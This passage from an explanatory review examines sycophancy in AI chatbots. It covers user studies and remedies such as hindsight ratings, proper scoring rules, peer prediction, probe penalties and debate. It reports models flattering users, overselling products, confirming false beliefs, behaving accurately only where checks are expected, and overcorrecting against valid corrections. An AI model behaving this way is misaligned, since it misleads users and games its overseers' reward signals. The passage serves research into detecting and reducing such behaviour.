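Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer study, in which they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics chosen because uncritical approval could do harm. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They weren't significantly more certain of their views than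 the neutral group, but they were more certain than people with the challenging chatbot.

The clearest effects involved participants' relationships with other people. At the end of the experiment, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Their preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller. They spent no less time with others, and their intellectual humility didn't change detectably. These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the findings need replication. The chatbot also didn't remember earlier conversations, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when someone returns to the same belief for weeks with a chatbot that does.

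### Do users want more agreement?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that users reward sycophancy. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. But a person can prefer such a chatbot without wanting flattery. Like Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper readers, someone who believes she behaved well has reason to think that an advisor who agrees with her is better informed. People would also probably dislike a chatbot that condemned everything they did.

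A study that included a neutral chatbot gives better evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, then pick the one they would most want to continue talking to. Of these people, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Those who picked it often said that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

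Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy than ordinary chatbots provide. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, a choice that had a small chance of taking effect. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant.

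The two findings are compatible if users like agreement up to a point. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a very sycophantic chatbot with a fairly sycophantic one. How much agreement users prefer may also depend on the subject, since someone estimating a tax bill needs less sympathy than someone who has quarrelled with a friend.

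To see how sycophantic other models are, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies. All raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none matched its more sycophantic version. The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. But they measured only first replies on the economic tasks, so they would have missed flattery that builds up over a long conversation or appears mainly in personal advice.

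Cheng and colleagues fear that demand keeps rising as models agree more with users. If so, a company that trained its models on ratings or return visits would keep making them more sycophantic. They therefore doubt that market forces will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest instead that demand peaks near the present level of agreement, in which case a company has no reason to make its models more sycophantic. It could still do so by mistake, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4o in April 2025, after users in its trial seemed to like the new version.

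If demand peaks at some level of sycophancy, companies would also have a reason not to go below it, because a company that made its model neutral could lose customers to competitors. It could let users choose a style, since 45 per cent of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred one of the other two chatbots, but the majority would then keep the sycophantic one. The level users like best may also not inform them best. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices converged more on tasks where the chatbot raised more considerations against their leaning. Participants in these studies rated the chatbots before learning how the advice would turn out, so their ratings can't show what customers would want once they knew which advice had been good.

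## Experiments on remedies

In the approval-weight model, an advisor shades his report in proportion to w, the weight he puts on agreement. Developers can lower w by rewarding accuracy more or agreement less. They can also keep the advisor from learning what the evaluator believes, or compare his report with another advisor's.

### Rating advice after the outcome

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it will turn out. *RLHS* tests training on ratings given after the evaluator has seen an outcome. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so another language model simulates what the customer does with the advice and what happens next. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before choosing the better of two conversations. The simulator determines whether a product suits the customer without relying on the advisor's claims about it, so the advisor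 gains nothing by raising false hopes.

In the main experiment, small Llama models advised customers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the advisor could see which products had the feature. One version of the advisor was trained on ratings that a larger model gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings that the larger model gave after being told whether the purchase met the customer's need. Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other.

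| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Customers of the first version therefore did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but at first they were as satisfied as the others. A trial that recorded only immediate ratings, like the one OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update, would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

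The method reduced sycophancy in the narrower sense much less. On a general benchmark where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. Every customer in the shop hoped that the product had the feature, so the training mostly taught the model not to oversell.

Late ratings can also miss mistakes. In the experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer the advisor had talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. The simulator may also be wrong. If it reproduced a user's false belief that muscle turns into fat, its outcomes would reward the advisor for agreeing.

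### Scoring reports against the truth

When developers can find out the truth, they can score the report itself and ignore satisfaction. Suppose an advisor thinks a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true. He reports a probability m and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between m and the truth, which is 1 or 0. His expected penalty is

0.3(1 − m)² + 0.7m² = 0.21 + (m − 0.3)².

If an advisor believes an event has a 0.3 probability, his expected penalty under squared error is 0.21 if he reports 0.3 and 0.37 if he reports 0.7. No other report does better than 0.3. Squared error is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an advisor expects the best score when he reports honestly. Many plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between his report and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), his best report would be 0.

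Suppose the advisor also receives an approval bonus of 0.2 times the report, because the user hopes the claim is true. He then minimises (m − 0.3)² − 0.2m, and his best report rises to 0.4. If the user hoped the claim was false and the bonus were 0.2 times (1 − m), he would report 0.2. So a proper scoring rule doesn't make an advisor honest if something else still rewards agreement, but it does limit the distortion. Making the accuracy penalty ten times larger would lower the report from 0.4 to 0.31.

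The distortion grows quickly when developers know the truth only some of the time. If they can score a random quarter of the reports but the bonus applies to all of them, the model does best by reporting 0.7. They could compensate by making the penalty four times larger on the reports they score, but this works only if the model can't tell which questions those will be. Otherwise it can be accurate only on questions they can check, such as arithmetic, and agreeable on the rest, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned which users would reward bad advice. The reformed audits in Gujarat avoided this problem because engineers repeated a random selection of readings without warning.

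### Scoring reports against each other

Many questions have no answer to look up. *Peer prediction* scores an advisor by comparing his report with another advisor's. Simply paying the two to agree would fail because it can reward misreporting. Suppose everyone gives a claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each advisor has a separate signal that is right 75 per cent of the time. An advisor whose signal is "false" still thinks there is a 54 per cent chance that the other's is "true", so he would say "true" to match.

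Peer prediction turns an advisor's report into a forecast of what the other advisor will say. If he says "false", the forecast is a 54 per cent chance that the other says "true", and if he says "true", it is 71 per cent. The developer scores the forecast by squared error. An advisor whose signal is "false" expects an error of 0.25 if he reports it honestly and 0.28 if he doesn't, so he does better by being honest as long as the other advisor is honest.

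Both advisors would do better by always saying "true", which would reduce their average error from 0.22 to 0.08. Developers can remove this incentive by rewarding advisors only to the extent that their answers to the same question match more often than their answers to unrelated questions. Sycophants can still earn the reward if both know the user's opinion on each question and repeat it. Their answers will then vary from question to question and always match, although neither has reported what he knows.

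*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using an expert model with only 7 billion to help score them. Across 85 domains, the larger models scored higher, and scores correlated positively with accuracy. A small model can therefore help rank much larger ones without an answer key. Training ordinary Llama models on the peer-prediction reward didn't seem to change them much. The experiments measured the quality of answers. Testing peer prediction against sycophancy would require giving all the models the same user's mistaken opinion. The three Llama models may also share errors, which peer prediction can't distinguish from shared knowledge.

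### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a rougher one. They trained a probe to tell sycophantic answers from others using a reward model's internal activity. The probe gives each answer a sycophancy score S, and the new reward is

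original reward − λS.

They chose λ so that, among answers to the same request, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward, leaving the original reward with more influence.

Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty by having a language model comment on each of 300 poems three times, once for a user who liked the poem, once for a user who disliked it and once for a user who gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The *positivity gap* is the percentage of poems for which the comment to the user who liked the poem was more positive than the neutral comment, minus the percentage for which the comment to the user who disliked it was. The gap should be near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for a completely sycophantic one. When Papadatos and Freedman used the original reward to select the best of up to 32 comments, the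 gap widened as the number of comments grew, but it narrowed when they added the penalty.

Papadatos and Freedman tested only the selection of finished answers. A model trained against the probe would have more opportunity to learn wording that the probe misses, and they cite evidence that probes can be brittle. The positivity gap also doesn't measure whether the comments were fair, since a model that called every poem mediocre would have a gap of zero.

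A penalty for sycophancy depends on accurate detection, and detectors can confuse sycophancy with ordinary helpfulness. *FIGS* (2026) gives its AI judge detailed rules to prevent this. The judge should count a reversal after pressure as sycophancy only if the user gave no new reasons, and it shouldn't call a first draft biased merely because it is the text the user asked for.

Developers can also misread a model's internal activity. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) first described one internal feature as the assistant confirming that it had understood the user, but later revised this to the assistant pointing out a supposed flaw in the user's premise to justify not complying. A developer who trusted the first description and penalised the feature might have discouraged the assistant from correcting users.

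### When the model learns to disagree

Developers can do harm by penalising agreement with users who are right, even if they detect agreement perfectly. In an invented example, a model receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with the user and 0.5 for a correct answer. Before training, it agrees half the time, whether or not the user is right. The table shows how often it agrees after training at an optimisation strength of 2.

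| Penalty for agreement | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 5% |

A test that used only mistaken users would rank the largest penalty, 2, as the best. But if users are right half the time, the model answers correctly in 61 per cent of cases with either no penalty or a penalty of 2, and in 73 per cent with a penalty of 1. If users are right four times in five, both penalties lower accuracy, from 82 per cent with no penalty to 73 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 41 per cent with a penalty of 2. Agreement is often correct, and a penalty that ignores this makes the model disregard useful information from users.

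*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that common measures of sycophancy score how far a model gives way to the user, with zero as the best result, so they can't show that a model has begun to lean against the user.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested directly for overcorrection. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, a user suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on examples meant to reduce sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of these corrections. A Llama 2 model that reasoned step by step accepted 75 per cent, but the same approach did badly at resisting wrong suggestions. Models trained with the study's own method, which applies reinforcement learning to their reasoning, resisted wrong suggestions well and accepted 65 to 80 per cent of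 the right ones.

A low acceptance rate isn't always a fault, since a hesitant user's suggestion is weak evidence. As with SycEval's objections, the fairest test compares right and wrong suggestions worded the same way.

Training examples can teach a model to agree or disagree with users regardless of whether they are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers as well. Training on users who are always wrong could instead teach a model to reject right answers. If the examples include both kinds of user and the wording doesn't distinguish them, the model has to work out the answer to do well.

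Teaching a model to resist pressure from users may make it more stubborn in general. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that remedies should preserve a model's ability to change its mind. One of the prompts used in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* instructs the model not to change its answer merely because the user pushes back. This is a good instruction, but a model may apply it too broadly and keep its answer even when the user gives a good reason to change it.

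### Hiding the user's opinion

An advisor who doesn't know his supervisor's opinion can't slant his report towards it. In the numerical illustration of Prendergast's model, the advisor gets a hint of his supervisor's finding and gives it most of the weight in his report. Without the hint, the report that earns him the most is half his own signal, which is also his honest estimate. The supervisor's expected squared error falls from 0.48 to 0.33, and the firm can still pay for effort.

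Developers can hide a user's opinion from a language model by rewording her message. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into claims that expressed different degrees of certainty. Two language models graded the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Scores were close to zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher for claims. They rose further when the user said "I believe" and again when she said "I am convinced".

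Dubois and colleagues next compared ways of handling the claims. Their estimates imply the following odds that an answer scores above any given level of sycophancy.

| Treatment of the user's claim | Odds compared with no remedy |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 54% |
| Tell the model to turn the claim into a question, then answer it | 38% |
| Have another model write the question, and pass on only that | 19% |

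Only the best of the three methods hides the original claim from the model that answers. The UK AI Security Institute, where Dubois and colleagues work, recommends the simpler version to developers, who can add it to the system prompt. The institute advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it.

Part of the improvement may come from how the graders scored the answers, because a reply to a neutral question has no stated opinion to agree with. The questions also had no clear answers, so the experiment can't show that the advice became more accurate. The comparison with a plain instruction is still useful because many people rely on such instructions. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic or influenced by the user's premise mostly had little effect and made some models worse.

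Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever the user's opinion. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) did this with artificial examples in which the right answer didn't depend on that opinion. The training worked best after the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't identify as true or false, presumably because the model could learn nothing from those except which answer to give. According to Papadatos and Freedman, sycophancy fell by an average of 20 per cent on the kind of question used in training, but did not fall on questions about politics or philosophy.

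*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) takes the training answers from the model itself. The model first answers a question in which the user states no preference. It then learns to give the same answer when the user says she prefers a wrong one. Developers don't need an answer key, but if the model's first answer is wrong, they train it to repeat the error.

Hiding the user's opinion from the model also hides whatever the user knows. In the running example, an advisor who doesn't know what the decision-maker expects can only report his signal of 2, and she has to combine it with her own prior to reach 6. If she takes the 2 as a final estimate, she does as badly as if a complete sycophant had told her 10. Rewording also does not remove misconceptions that the model has already learned from its raters.

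### A second advisor

A patient who doubts her doctor can ask another, but this helps less if both doctors want to please her and know what she thinks. Suppose each doctor has an approval weight of one half and receives a separate signal of 2. Together the signals justify an estimate of 4.67, but each doctor reports 8. If the patient takes both reports as honest, she will estimate 7.33, and their agreement may make her overconfident.

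A decision-maker learns more by telling two advisors different opinions. Suppose each advisor's own estimate is 6, and she tells one that she expects 10 and the other that she expects 4. They report 8 and 5. The reports differ by 3 and her stated opinions differ by 6, so she can infer that w, the weight each advisor puts on her opinion, is one half, and work back to 6 from either report. She can do the same with a single AI model in two separate conversations. The method assumes that the model shifts its answers toward her opinion by the same proportion each time and doesn't treat that opinion as evidence.

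In a *debate*, two models argue before a judge, usually for different answers. The argument for debate is that exposing a false claim should be easier than defending one. Whether it is depends on what the judge can check. Suppose the judge holds a mistaken belief, the models choose their positions, and only the winner earns a reward. If one model agrees with her and the other disagrees, the one that disagrees wins only if it can show her the mistake, which it can do with probability q. If both take the same position, each has an even chance of winning.

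Whatever the other model does, each model does better by contradicting her if q is above one half and by agreeing with her if q is below one half. When q is below one half, both models confirm her mistake, and neither raises the objection that might have corrected it. Developers could require one model to oppose her, which guarantees that she hears the objection. But that model will also oppose her when she is right, so she still has to judge the arguments herself.

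Judges may find this difficult, as participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment did when they never learned the correct answers. But the assistants in that experiment argued unopposed, and an opponent might have exposed some of the errors. Evidence from human advisors is somewhat encouraging, since Cafemutual's report on the Indian insurance experiments credited competition and disclosure of commissions with better advice.

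### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the outcome | A delay, or a good simulation of the consequences | The evaluator never sees what she missed, or the simulation is wrong |
| Scoring against the truth | A known truth for an unpredictable sample of questions | The model is accurate only where it expects a check |
| Peer prediction | Advisors with independent information | Both repeat the user's opinion |
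| Penalising agreement | A reliable agreement detector, and knowledge of when the user is wrong | The model rejects valid corrections |
| Hiding the opinion | A way to separate the question from the user's view | The model loses evidence that the user had |
| Second advisor or debate | Independent advisors, and a judge who can check what they dispute | Both please the same judge |

Developers can combine some of these remedies. For example, peer prediction becomes harder to exploit if the models never see the user's opinion. For questions about arithmetic or a product's features, developers can check answers directly against the truth and may need little else.

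Personal advice is much harder. A quarrel between sisters has no correct answer to check against and often no clear outcome. The user's own account is most of the evidence, so without it a model would have little to base its advice on. A remedy could keep the account but hide which sister is asking. Dubois and colleagues found that changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy only slightly, and less than a plain instruction did, perhaps because the new wording still identified the opinion as the user's. A retelling that described both sisters in the third person would remove that clue, although a one-sided account might still reveal who wrote it.
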